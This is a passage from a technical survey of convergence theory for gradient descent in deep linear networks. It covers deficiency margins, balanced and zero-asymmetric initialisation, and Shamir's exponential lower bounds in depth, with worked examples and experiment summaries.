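For a square W, each of the L terms is at least σ_min(W)^{2(L−1)/L}, so their sum is at least L times that. For a rectangular W, the extra input or output directions count as having singular value zero, so all but one of the terms may be zero. The general lower bound is therefore σ_min(W)^{2(L−1)/L}, without the factor L.

The loss then satisfies

dℓ/dt ≤ −σ_min(W)^{2(L−1)/L} ‖G‖_F² = −2σ_min(W)^{2(L−1)/L} ℓ.

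Whatever σ_min(W) is, the right-hand side is never positive, so the loss never rises. The margin then keeps σ_min(W) at c or above, and

ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−2c^{2(L−1)/L} t} ℓ(0).

Cohen and Razin extend this argument to any strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature is at least some α > 0 in every direction. They redefine the margin by comparing losses instead of distances, and the exponent gains a factor of α. For squared error on raw data, α is the smallest eigenvalue of the input covariance matrix. The gradient-flow result therefore does not need whitening, as long as the examples span the input space.

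The preconditioner also makes training speed depend on depth. Its factors grow with the singular values of W, so W moves fastest along directions that are already strong in it. After a start near zero, those are the directions in which W has already moved, so the effect is like momentum. When many matrices fit the data, it also creates a bias towards low rank. Arora, Cohen and Hazan tested whether depth speeds up training on a regression problem with 2,565 examples from chemical gas sensors, tuning the step size separately for each depth. With squared error, two or three layers trained slightly slower than one. With the fourth power of the error, extra layers made training much faster. Plain gradient descent on three layers was then faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta on a single layer, although both methods adapt the step size for each weight. Adam, a third such method, was faster still.

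They also proved that, for networks with one output and more than two layers, no penalty added to the loss can reproduce this motion. The preconditioned gradient has a non-zero integral around certain closed loops, which the gradient of a function never has. The result requires only that the loss has a continuous, non-zero gradient near W = 0.

### What finite steps add

With finite steps, the conserved matrices drift. The changes proportional to η cancel, as they do under gradient flow, but a change of order η²‖G‖_F² remains at each step. Arora and colleagues bound the total drift using the decrease in the loss. Each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)c^{2(L−1)/L}‖G‖_F², and the loss starts at no more than ½‖Φ‖_F² and cannot fall below zero. The sum of ‖G‖_F² over the whole run is therefore at most ‖Φ‖_F²/(ηc^{2(L−1)/L}). Multiplying this sum by η² shows that the bound on the total drift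 is proportional to η, however long training lasts. The limit on η keeps the total below δ, so layers that start δ-balanced remain 2δ-balanced throughout training.

Since W stays within ‖Φ‖_F of Φ, its spectral norm is at most 2‖Φ‖_F. Near-balance then keeps each layer's spectral norm to at most (4‖Φ‖_F)^{1/L}. This bound controls another effect of finite steps, the terms in η², η³ and so on that appear in the product of L updated layers but not in gradient flow.

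In the final estimate, imperfect balance leaves at least three quarters of the lower bound on the preconditioner, and the other errors use up at most one more quarter. The remaining half gives

ℓ(t+1) ≤ (1 − η σ_min(W(t))^{2(L−1)/L}) ℓ(t).

The budget argument for near-balance assumes that the loss has fallen at every earlier step. Showing that the loss falls again at the next step requires near-balance, so the proof establishes both together by induction.

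### A small example

Take three layers, an identity start and Φ = diag(1.2, 0.9). The starting distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224 and σ_min(Φ) = 0.9, so the margin is c ≈ 0.676. The norm ‖Φ‖_F is exactly 1.5. The theorem then permits a step size of

0.676^{10/3} / (6144 · 27 · 1.5^{14/3}) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

A millionfold cut in the loss needs log(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 divided by ηc^{4/3} ≈ 1.47 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 94 million steps.

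The actual behaviour of gradient descent is easy to compute here because the problem splits into two scalar problems. Each layer's two eigenvalues start at 1 and follow s ← s + ηs²(μ − s³), one with μ = 1.2 and the other with μ = 0.9.

| Network | Step size | Steps for a millionfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, guaranteed | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94 million |
| Three layers, actual | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 9 million |
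| Three layers, actual | 0.1 | 20 |
| One layer, guaranteed (same formulas with L = 1) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 420,000 |
| One layer, actual | 0.1 | 66 |

The guarantee is pessimistic mainly because the step size it permits is so small. At that step size, its bound on the number of steps is only about ten times too high, partly because it omits the factor L that square matrices provide. The same factor explains why three layers need fewer steps than one at η = 0.1. Using the same step size for both favours the deeper network, though, because a single layer can use η = 1 and reach the target in one step, while the three-layer network becomes unstable at its balanced minimum once η exceeds about 0.52.

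### How close the start has to be

For an identity start, the margin is positive exactly when ‖I − Φ‖_F < σ_min(Φ). If Φ lies within 0.5 of the identity, its smallest singular value is above 0.5, so the condition holds. The corresponding radius in Bartlett, Helmbold and Long is 0.037. Some targets further than 0.5 from the identity also qualify. In the plane, the margin condition allows rotations of up to about 41 degrees, compared with 1.5 degrees under the earlier theorem.

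No larger radius works for every target, since diag(0.5, 1, …, 1) is exactly 0.5 from the identity and has no margin. Yet gradient descent from the identity reaches this target, as it does every symmetric target with positive eigenvalues. These targets include diag(4, 1), whose distance from the identity is 3 and whose smallest singular value is 1. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully cover this case, and describe it as something of a singularity because all the layers stay equal throughout training.

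A start near zero is the usual choice in practice, and it has no margin if Φ has rank two or more. At W = 0 the distance to the target is ‖Φ‖_F, the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. With at least two non-zero singular values, this is larger than the smallest of them. By the triangle inequality, any W with a positive margin has

‖W‖_F > ‖Φ‖_F − σ_min(Φ).

For the target diag(1.2, 0.9), the norm of W must start above 0.6. For the identity target in 100 dimensions, whose norm is 10, it must start above 9.

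A target of full rank r has σ_min(Φ)² ≤ ‖Φ‖_F²/r, so the starting loss must be less than 1/r of the loss at W = 0. With r = 100, the starting loss must be more than 99% lower than the loss from predicting zero everywhere. Wu and colleagues object that the margin condition still requires a small initial loss, which makes the convergence "local in nature". This is plainly right for targets of high rank. The theorem gives the size of the region near a minimum from which gradient descent converges, and a rate at every depth, but it does not explain how gradient descent gets into that region from an ordinary start.

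### What "necessary" means

The margin requires Φ to have full rank. It also requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, because W could not have full rank otherwise. Arora and colleagues note that one could relax the condition on Φ if W started with exactly the same null spaces as Φ (the directions that a matrix or its transpose sends to zero). A random start would not meet this requirement.

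They also describe balance and the margin as necessary, in the sense that gradient descent may fail when either is missing. Their example of failure without balance uses an even number of scalar layers and the target 1. For a given step size, half of the layers start very large and the other half very small. The product of all the layers is c, so the margin is also c. With two layers, η = 0.1 and starting weights of 75 and 0.01, the product is 0.75 and the error is only −0.25. The gradient for the small weight is the error times the large weight, so the first step raises the small weight from 0.01 to about 1.9 and the product to 141. After the second step the product is about −51,000, and the weights keep growing with alternating signs.

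In this construction the bad start depends on the step size. Starting from 75 and 0.01, gradient descent would converge with a small enough step size, and gradient flow converges very fast because w_1² − w_2² is huge. The example rules out a single step size that works for every start with a given margin. Imbalance is harmful here because it makes the loss surface steep, but Zhang and Peyré's guarantee for two layers relies on a form of imbalance.

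Arora and colleagues reuse the negative result for the identity start at even depth to show what can happen without a margin. This failure is stronger because no change of step size can repair it, even though the layers are perfectly balanced and the starting gradient is not zero. But a missing margin does not always cause failure, as the target diag(4, 1) shows. So neither condition is necessary for convergence, and each excludes many starts that succeed along with some that fail.

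### Balanced initialisation

To get exact balance without starting at the identity, Arora and colleagues propose a random start that they call balanced initialisation:

1. Draw a random matrix A of the same shape as Φ.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values.
3. Set W_L = UΣ^{1/L} and W_1 = Σ^{1/L}Vᵀ, set every layer between them to Σ^{1/L}, and pad with zeros where a layer is wider.

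The product of the layers is A, and neighbouring layers are exactly balanced. Unlike in the power projection algorithm, the factorisation happens only once, before ordinary gradient descent begins.

Whether the start also has a margin depends on A. When the network predicts a single number, Φ is a row vector whose only singular value is its length ‖Φ‖. The condition ‖W − Φ‖ < ‖Φ‖ then describes a ball around Φ with the origin on its surface. A very small random W lies inside this ball if it points even slightly towards Φ, which happens with probability close to one half.

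This leads to a second theorem. For any probability p below ½, there are constants a and d′ for which the following holds. Let the network have one output and d ≥ d′ inputs, and draw the entries of A independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s ≤ ‖Φ‖/(√a · d). If

η ≤ (s²d)^{4−2/L} / (10⁵ L³ ‖Φ‖^{10−6/L}),

then with probability at least p, the loss is at most ε after

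(4/η) · [ln 4 · (‖Φ‖/(s²d))^{2−2/L} + ‖Φ‖^{2/L−2} · ln(‖Φ‖²/(8ε))]

steps. For p = 0.25, it is enough that d and a are both at least 100.

The proof applies the main theorem twice. The first application begins at initialisation, where the margin may be as small as s²d/(2‖Φ‖). It gives the first term in the bracket, which accounts for the slow steps away from the saddle at the origin. The second application begins once the distance to Φ has halved, when the margin is ‖Φ‖/2, and gives the second term.

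The theorem leaves out the half of the starts that point away from Φ, but most of these succeed too, at least under gradient flow. With one output, the equation of motion of Arora, Cohen and Hazan simplifies to

dW/dt = −‖W‖^{2−2/L} (G + (L−1) · Pr_W G),

where Pr_W G is the part of G along W. The part of the motion perpendicular to W always turns it towards Φ. Only a start that points exactly away from Φ shrinks to zero without turning, and with more than one input such a start has probability zero.

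### Experiments

Arora and colleagues tested balanced initialisation on the same gas-sensor data, with 128 features per example and a single numerical output. They whitened the inputs and scaled the outputs so that ‖Φ‖_F = 1. The networks had three or eight layers, with 32 units per hidden layer. For each standard deviation of the starting weights, they tried step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 1 and recorded the fastest run to come within 10⁻⁵ of the lowest loss.

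Arora et al. first drew the entries of every layer independently. With three layers, the network converged within a few hundred steps for a range of standard deviations, and took orders of magnitude longer outside it. With eight layers, that range was narrow, and many runs outside it had not converged after a million steps. With balanced initialisation, both networks converged quickly for nearly every standard deviation tried.

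This comparison changes both the size of W and the balance between the layers. In the independent scheme, s is the standard deviation of the entries of each layer, but in the balanced scheme it is the standard deviation of the entries of W. With s = 0.001 and eight layers, the entries of W have a typical size of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the independent scheme and about 0.001 in the balanced one. Arora and colleagues mention both control over the size of W and balance between the layers as advantages of their scheme, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of each, and the size of W alone could account for much of the difference.

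The guarantee is far from these measurements. For 128 inputs, ‖Φ‖ = 1, three layers and the largest s that the second theorem allows with a = 100, the permitted step size is about 8 × 10⁻²¹ and the guaranteed number of steps is about 2 × 10²⁶. In double-precision arithmetic, a step that small would be lost to rounding.

A further experiment went beyond the theory by using a small non-linear network from a tutorial for the software library TensorFlow, trained to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 32 units that replace negative values with zero, and trains on random batches of 100 images. Arora and colleagues left the step size at its default of 0.01 and compared the training loss after ten passes through the data. Balanced initialisation again gave faster and more stable training across standard deviations. Both experiments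 measured only training loss, so they provide no evidence about predictions on new data.

For independently drawn layers, Arora and colleagues analysed the two conditions separately and did not establish how often both hold together. Smaller starting weights make δ-balance more likely for any fixed δ, and with one output they give a positive margin with probability close to one half. However, shrinking the weights cannot guarantee both conditions. When the starting weights are scaled by s, the imbalance between layers falls in proportion to s². The margin cannot exceed ‖W‖, which falls like s^L, so the δ that the main theorem allows falls at least as fast as s^{2L}. At depth two or more, the allowed imbalance therefore shrinks faster than the actual imbalance. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves convergence in polynomial time for random starts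 by a different method, which requires wide layers.

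## Shamir (2018): training time that grows exponentially with depth

People usually draw the starting weights independently at random, and the convergence theorems for identity and balanced starts do not cover this case. Shamir studied gradient descent from such random starts when every layer is a single number w_i, so that the loss depends only on the product p = w_1w_2…w_L. He proved that, under mild conditions, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the depth L.

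The loss f(p) stays fixed while the depth grows. It must be differentiable, and for p ≥ −½ it must be strictly increasing, with a bounded slope on every bounded interval. Its infimum must also be less than f(−½), its smallest value for p ≥ −½, so the network has to make the product negative to get close to the infimum. The squared loss with target −1, ½(p + 1)², meets these conditions, since its minimum is 0 and it is at least ⅛ for p ≥ −½. The logistic loss log(1 + eᵖ), which is common in classification, meets them too. Similar results hold for a positive target, with the signs reversed.

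### Xavier initialisation

Xavier initialisation draws independent weights with mean zero, scaled so that signals keep their size on average. When each layer is a single number, the variance is 1. The product p of the L weights then has mean square 1 at every depth, but a typical product is far smaller. ln|p| is a sum of L independent terms, and for a standard Gaussian weight the average of ln|w| is about −0.635. The geometric mean of |p|, which measures its typical size, is therefore about e^{−0.635L}.

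| Depth | Typical size of the product | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.011 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

The root mean square stays at 1 only because of rare, very large products. *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods in Randomly Initialized Deep Networks* (Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for uniformly distributed weights, the median of |p| falls like e^{−0.45L} while the mean of |p|³ grows without bound.

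The derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is f′(p) times the product of the other L − 1 weights. With 20 Gaussian weights and the target −1, its magnitude is typically about 6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the vanishing gradient problem, long known to practitioners. Shamir's Theorem 1 turns it into a lower bound on training time. With probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as L grows, gradient descent needs at least e^{cL} steps to bring the excess loss below a fixed constant. Here c > 0 depends on the loss and the weight distribution, but not on L.

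The theorem puts two conditions on that distribution. The probability that a weight lies within a distance a of zero must be at most proportional to a, which holds for any bounded density. The mean of |w| must also be below 1, which rules out only weights that are −1 or +1 with equal probability. The product of such weights doesn't shrink with depth, but gradient descent never reaches the target if the product starts with the wrong sign and the steps are small.

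A tiny gradient at the start does not prove the theorem, because the gradient might grow as soon as the weights move. If one weight were 10⁻⁹, moving it by another 10⁻⁹ would double the derivatives for all the others. The first condition makes such weights unlikely. If every weight has absolute value at least δ, then multiplying a product of L − 1 weights by a factor r means moving the weights a distance of at least

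δ ln r / √(L − 1).

For some constant C, every weight is very likely to exceed e^{−CL} in absolute value, and every product of L − 1 weights is very likely to be below e^{−2CL}. The derivatives can therefore at most roughly double before the weights have moved a distance of order e^{−CL}/√L. Each step covers at most about η√L e^{−2CL}, so this takes on the order of e^{CL}/(ηL) steps. Meanwhile, p stays close to zero, so for the target −1 the loss stays near ½, its value when the network outputs zero.

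The bound holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with L, up to a limit. At any minimum of ½(p + 1)², the loss has curvature Σ 1/w_j², which is at least L because the absolute values of the weights multiply to 1. Gradient descent is therefore unstable at every minimum when the step size exceeds 2/L, so exponentially large steps would be useless near a solution.

Orvieto and colleagues add that the second derivatives vanish too, so gradient descent lacks the strong downward curvature that can let it leave a saddle quickly despite a small gradient. The second derivatives with respect to two different weights shrink at the same exponential rate as the gradient, and those with respect to a single weight shrink at twice that rate. A deep chain of single numbers therefore starts on a plateau almost flat in every direction.

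### Starting near 1 with a negative target

Weights close to 1 avoid this plateau at the start, because their product is neither tiny nor huge. Theorem 2 assumes that every weight lies within L^{−a} of 1 for some a > 0 and that the product of the weights lies between two positive constants. If the step size is below a certain constant, gradient descent again needs exponentially many steps in L. Unlike Theorem 1, this result depends on the sign of the target. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long proved that with a positive target and all weights exactly 1, gradient descent converges in a polynomial number of steps.

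Shamir illustrates the argument with a run on seven weights and the target −1. At first every derivative is positive, so all the weights shrink together. Their product shrinks much faster than the weights do. If every weight is ¾, the product of seven weights is 0.13 and the product of 50 is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The derivatives shrink with the product, and training stalls. Eventually the smallest weight crosses zero, which reverses the sign of the derivatives for all the other weights. Those weights begin to grow, the negative weight keeps moving away from zero, and the product approaches −1.

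The stall is long only if no weight reaches zero well before the others, which the conservation law for w_j² − w_k² ensures. Finite steps change these differences, but by at most a constant times η²p² per step, and p falls quickly enough to keep the total change small. When L is large and η is small, every weight therefore lies between ⅔ and ¾ at some step. From then on, the product p is at most (¾)^L, so no weight moves by more than a constant times η(¾)^L per step. The weights must still fall to ½ before any of them can turn negative, and that alone takes exponentially many steps in L.

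If the weights are exactly equal, they never cross zero under gradient flow, and even falling from ¾ to ½ takes about 31 units of time with 10 layers, 15,000 with 20 and 9.6 million with 30. At η = 0.001, each unit takes a thousand steps.

### A nearly matching upper bound

Theorem 3 shows that gradient descent does converge in the end. It covers squared loss with a fixed negative target y and a start with p > y. The weights must be bounded, and so must the products that leave out any two of them. The absolute values of any two weights must also differ by at least a fixed negative power of L. For step sizes that are a small enough power of 1/L, the excess loss is below ε after at most

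e^{Õ(L)} · max{1, log(1/ε)}

steps, where Õ(L) means L times a power of log L. The exponents in the lower and upper bounds therefore differ only by constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a symmetry to reduce the problem to positive weights. Flipping the signs of some weights, and the sign of the target if the number of flips is odd, leaves the path of gradient descent the same except for those reversed signs. When the weights and the target are all positive, p starts below the target and all the weights grow. The squared length of the gradient is then always at least an exponentially small multiple of the loss, so gradient descent converges at a linear rate with an exponentially small constant.

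If the target is negative, the gaps between the weights widen as long as all of them are positive. The smallest weight reaches zero first, and the others are still at least some power of 1/L when it does. The product of those other weights is therefore at least e^{−Õ(L)}, so the smallest weight moves by at least η times that amount at each step. Once it has crossed zero, flipping its sign and the target's reduces the problem to the case in which all the weights grow.

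### Experiments with 25 × 25 layers

The theorems also hold for larger square layers if the target and all the starting layers are diagonal, because the problem then splits into separate scalar ones. For non-diagonal starting layers, Shamir ran experiments with 25 × 25 layers and the target −I. He used depths from 2 to 8, a step size of 10⁻³ and 50 runs for each depth and starting scheme. A run ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after 10⁹ steps.

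| Start | Variance of the Gaussian entries | Growth in the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 1/25 | exponential |
| Identity plus larger noise | 1/(25L) | not exponential |
| Identity plus smaller noise | 1/(25L)² | exponential |

Shamir's averages include only the runs that finished, so they understate the time needed wherever some runs reached the cap. Seven depths are too few to distinguish an exponential from a steep power of L with much confidence. Wu and colleagues describe the growth with the larger noise as polynomial, a slightly stronger claim than Shamir's statement that he saw no exponential growth.

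The larger noise has, up to a constant factor, the greatest variance that keeps the expected size of the end-to-end matrix bounded at every depth. It moves the layers quite far from the identity. At depth 8, the noise matrix has a spectral norm of about 0.7, compared with 0.05 for the smaller noise.

Shamir suggests that matrices often escape exponential training times because they can avoid zero. A single number must pass through zero to change sign, whereas a path between two matrices can go around any particular point. In his own 25-dimensional experiment, however, −I has determinant −1, so a continuous path to it from near the identity must pass through a non-invertible matrix. Only one of that matrix's 25 singular values has to be zero, and the others can stay large. In further experiments with other losses, Shamir found that exponential training times were not particularly common.

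### Other widths, starts and algorithms

Theorems 1 and 2 apply to networks with layers of width one, trained by plain gradient descent from two standard kinds of initialisation. Shamir stresses that they do not show deep linear networks to be unlearnable in general. Wu and colleagues proved that initialising the last layer at zero and the others at the identity avoids the exponential delay. Sufficiently wide layers with random initial weights also avoid it, according to *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

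Modestly increasing the width does not prevent exponentially slow training. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) extends the lower bound to networks with Gaussian initialisation in which no layer, including the input and output, is wider than about L^{1−γ}, for some γ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 0.9, the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times ‖Y‖_F² for a number of steps exponential in L^γ. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 times ‖Y‖_F², so training makes almost no progress during those steps. The proof uses the change in a vector's length as it passes through the layers. A Gaussian layer of width m preserves the squared length on average, but multiplies the average length by at most 1 − 0.1/m. When L is much larger than m, these reductions compound to make the output exponentially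 small.

Layers that stay very close to the identity avoid this problem. In the residual networks of Zhang and Peyré, if every layer stays within B/L of the identity, then L − 1 layers multiply the size of a signal by at least (1 − B/L)^{L−1}, which approaches e^{−B} as the depth L grows. For fixed B, their conditional convergence rate therefore does not get worse with depth.

Changing the algorithm can also remove the delay, because only methods whose steps shrink with the gradient are slow on the plateau. RMSprop divides each derivative by a running average of its recent size. Orvieto and colleagues found that the number of steps it took to converge on chains of single numbers with a positive target did not depend on depth. Adding random noise to gradient descent also helped, but it was still orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop.

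Sign descent goes further by using only the sign of each derivative. In its continuous-time form, every weight moves at speed 1. If the weights start near 1 with slightly different values and the target is −1, the smallest weight takes about one unit of time to reach zero, and the product takes about one more to reach −1, at any depth. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) studied sign descent as a simple stand-in for Adam on networks with diagonal layers. It escaped saddles faster than gradient descent with small steps, and its advantage grew with depth. As Shamir points out, changing the algorithm does not explain why plain gradient descent from standard random starts often works well in practice.

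### Depth as an accelerator

Shamir contrasts his result with Arora, Cohen and Hazan's finding that extra layers can speed up training. The two results are compatible because the factor ‖W‖^{2−2/L} in the equation of motion for one output speeds up training when W is large but slows it down when W is close to zero. Arora, Cohen and Hazan also saw this slowdown when they trained deeper networks using the fourth power of the error as the loss. When the weights started near zero, the four-layer network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and the eight-layer network still seemed stuck after 100,000. When the weights started at the identity, both networks improved immediately and trained faster than a single layer.

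Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks with one output trained on squared error. They assume that the variance of the inputs falls off as a power law across directions, so the loss also falls as a power of time. Extra layers make this power steeper on difficult tasks, where the target depends heavily on directions in which the inputs vary little, but don't change it on easier tasks.

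Watanabe and colleagues measure training time only from when the network has left the plateau around zero. With L ≥ 3 layers and starting weights of scale s, leaving the plateau takes time of order s^{−(L−2)}. A deeper network that starts with small weights can therefore take longer overall to reach a given loss, even where depth improves the later rate.

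## Wu, Wang and Ma (2019): starting the last layer at zero

Shamir proved that training takes exponentially long from two random initialisations that treat all layers alike. Wu and colleagues avoid this delay with a zero-asymmetric initialisation, which sets the last layer W_L to zero and every other layer to the identity matrix. Gradient descent then converges at a linear rate for every target matrix, and for a fixed target the number of steps grows no faster than L³. This initialisation meets neither of Arora and colleagues' conditions, because the last two layers are far from balanced and the network initially computes the zero map, which never has a positive deficiency margin.

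### The two-weight example again

For the loss ½(w_1w_2 + 1)², the zero-asymmetric start is (1, 0). The loss there is ½, the same as at the saddle, but the gradient is not zero. The derivative with respect to w_2 is w_1(w_1w_2 + 1) = 1, and the derivative with respect to w_1 is 0. The first step therefore changes only w_2, making it negative, as the target requires. With η = 0.1, the weights go to (1, −0.1), then to about (1.009, −0.19) and (1.024, −0.27).

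Under gradient flow, w_1² − w_2² keeps its starting value of 1. So w_1² = 1 + w_2², and w_1 never falls below 1. The path therefore stays at least a distance of 1 from the saddle and ends at about (1.27, −0.79), where the product w_1w_2 is −1. A path starting from (1, 1) has a conserved difference of 0 and leads straight into the saddle.

### The proof for gradient flow

Write D_j for the conserved matrix W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ. At the zero-asymmetric start, both terms are the identity for every pair of layers except the last pair, where W_L contributes zero. Hence

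D_1 = … = D_{L−2} = 0 and D_{L−1} = −I,

and gradient flow preserves these values. The last one says that

W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = I + W_LᵀW_L.

Let P = W_{L−1}…W_1 be the product of all layers but the last. In the middle of PPᵀ stands W_1W_1ᵀ, which equals W_2ᵀW_2 because D_1 = 0. After this replacement, the middle of the expression is W_2W_2ᵀW_2W_2ᵀ = (W_2W_2ᵀ)². Repeating the replacement through the remaining layers gives

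PPᵀ = (W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ)^{L−1} = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^{L−1}.

W_LᵀW_L has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of PPᵀ is at least 1. Every singular value of P is therefore at least 1, however W_L changes during training.

The gradient for the last layer is (W − Φ)Pᵀ. Multiplying by Pᵀ cannot shrink the error, so

‖∇_Lℓ‖_F² ≥ ‖W − Φ‖_F² = 2ℓ.

The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients of all the layers. Dropping every term but the last leaves dℓ/dt ≤ −2ℓ, and therefore

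ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−2t} ℓ(0).

The argument holds for any Φ, whatever its size and even if it has negative eigenvalues or low rank. The hidden layers only have to be at least as wide as the input. Any extra units can start with zero weights, in which case they have no effect.

Under gradient flow, the loss for a single layer that starts at zero is exactly e^{−2t}ℓ(0), so a deep network with this initialisation is never slower than ordinary linear regression. But the proof uses only the last layer's gradient, and the same bound would hold if all the other layers were frozen at the identity. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether training those layers speeds up convergence.

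With two layers, W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2 = I, so the support gap of Zhang and Peyré is 1 and their theorem gives the same rate. They use this start to show that their theorem still applies when one layer is entirely zero. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that the guaranteed rate for two-layer networks has two sources, the imbalance between the layers and the smallest singular value of their product. With the last layer at zero, the product starts at zero, so the initial guarantee comes entirely from the imbalance.

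### The last layer takes on the rotations

An identity start fails on symmetric targets with negative eigenvalues when the depth is even. The zero-asymmetric start avoids this problem, and Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) show why with a calculation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*. They start the last layer at zero and the others at αI, where α > 0. The first step changes only the last layer, which becomes ηα^{L−1}Φ and so has the same singular vectors as the target Φ.

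Let Φ have the singular value decomposition Φ = UΣVᵀ. From the first step on, the last layer has the form UZVᵀ and each of the others has the form VSVᵀ, where Z and S are diagonal. The matrix problem therefore splits into one scalar problem for each singular value μ of Φ, in which two numbers z and s must satisfy zs^{L−1} = μ. Singular values are never negative, so no scalar has to change sign. The other layers only stretch their inputs, so the last layer performs all the rotations and reflections in Φ.

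The value of α matters a great deal. For general α, the same proof gives only

ℓ(t) ≤ exp(−2α^{2(L−1)} t) ℓ(0).

With α = ½ and μ = 1, gradient flow spends about 117 units of time near zero with 10 layers and about 79,000 with 20. The delay again grows exponentially with depth, even though the last layer still starts at zero. The other layers must also preserve the lengths of the signals that pass through them. All orthogonal matrices do this, not just the identity, and the proof works for them without change.

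### Finite steps

For gradient descent with a fixed step size, Wu and colleagues require

η ≤ min{ 1/(4L³φ⁶), 1/(144L²φ⁴) }, where φ = max{2‖Φ‖_F, 3/√L, 1},

and prove that

ℓ(t) ≤ (1 − η/2)ᵗ ℓ(0).

For a fixed target, the largest permitted step size is of order 1/L³, so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of L³ log(1/ε) steps.

The L³ comes from the drift of the conserved matrices. One step changes each of D_1, …, D_{L−2} by at most 8η²φ²ℓ in spectral norm. Because the loss shrinks geometrically, its sum over all steps is at most 2ℓ(0)/η, which is no more than φ²/(4η). The total drift is therefore at most 2ηφ⁴. This drift makes the replacements in the formula for PPᵀ approximate, and their errors add up over the layers to at most L³φ²/2 times the drift. Limiting the drift to 1/(2L³φ²) keeps the total error below ¼ and gives the first bound on η. The second bound controls the higher-order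 terms in η.

For ten layers of width one and the target −1, φ = 2 and the two bounds on the step size are 1/256,000 and 1/230,400, so η can be at most about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Cutting the loss by a factor of a million then needs 13.8 divided by η/2, or about 7 million steps. With η = 0.05, which is too large for the theorem to apply, gradient descent achieves the same cut in 17 steps.

The guarantee gets much worse with dimension because φ grows with the Frobenius norm of the target. For ten layers and the target −I in 100 dimensions, φ = 20, and the guaranteed number of steps rises to about 7 × 10¹². Yet this problem is 100 identical copies of the scalar one, so the actual number of steps needed to reduce the loss a millionfold is the same as in one dimension.

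Wu and colleagues note that the proof still works after adding small independent Gaussian noise to all the initial weights, as long as the conserved matrices begin close enough to their ideal values. For most of these matrices the tolerance is of order 1/L³, so the noise has to be tiny in a deep network.

### Measured training times

Wu and colleagues measured how the number of steps depends on the depth L, tuning the step size by hand for each depth and stopping when the loss fell to 10⁻¹⁰. For the target −I, in 1 and in 100 dimensions, the number of steps grew roughly like L^{1/2}. For targets with random Gaussian entries, in 2 and in 100 dimensions, it grew roughly in proportion to L. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the number of steps by about 1.4 for −I and about 2 for the random targets, while the theorem's upper bound grows by a factor of 8.

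They also compared the zero-asymmetric start with a near-identity one, in which every layer is the identity plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/(dL), the larger of Shamir's two noise levels. The networks had six layers, the target was −I, and the step size was 0.01 for both starts. Only two of the five near-identity runs escaped the saddle region within the allotted steps, and those two then converged quickly. Gradient descent from the zero-asymmetric start showed no plateau.

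Five runs at one depth and one step size are weak evidence about how long the near-identity start takes in general, but the difference fits the theory. In an odd number of dimensions, a continuous path from near the identity to −I must pass through a non-invertible matrix. The zero-asymmetric start begins at such a matrix, and from there changes to the last layer can give the product a determinant of either sign.

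Wu and colleagues also tested non-linear residual networks, whose blocks map an input z to z + Uσ(Vz), with σ non-linear. They set every U and the output layer to zero and drew every V at random. They trained on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, at depths of 100, 200, 2,000 and 10,000, tuning the step size for each depth. This initialisation outperformed Xavier initialisation at every depth, and training with Xavier diverged at 2,000 and 10,000 layers.

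The comparison does not isolate the effect of the output layer, because all the residual blocks also start at zero. In a network with thousands of blocks, that difference alone could explain the blow-up, since with Xavier weights every block adds to the signal from the start and the additions compound.

### Data that are not whitened

The gradient-flow theorem extends to the loss ½‖WX − Y‖_F² on raw data. The gradient for the last layer is then (WX − Y)XᵀPᵀ, and the extra factor Xᵀ can shrink the error. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the squared gradient is still at least 2λℓ, and so

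ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−2λt} ℓ(0).

This requires λ > 0, which means XᵀX must be invertible. XᵀX has one row and one column per training example, so it is invertible only if the examples are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more examples than input dimensions, whereas whitening needs at least as many examples as dimensions. The bound can go to zero because a linear map can fit linearly independent examples exactly. With fewer examples than dimensions, many linear maps fit the data exactly, and the starting weights help determine which one training finds.

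With more examples than dimensions, λ = 0 and the bound is vacuous. Tracking the excess loss, ½‖(W − Ŵ)X‖_F², where Ŵ is a least-squares solution, fixes this. The rows of (W − Ŵ)X are combinations of the rows of X, and XᵀX scales the length of any such vector by at least its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The excess loss therefore decays at a rate of at least twice that eigenvalue, for any data. Zhang and Peyré's two-layer theorem contains the same eigenvalue when the loss is squared error.

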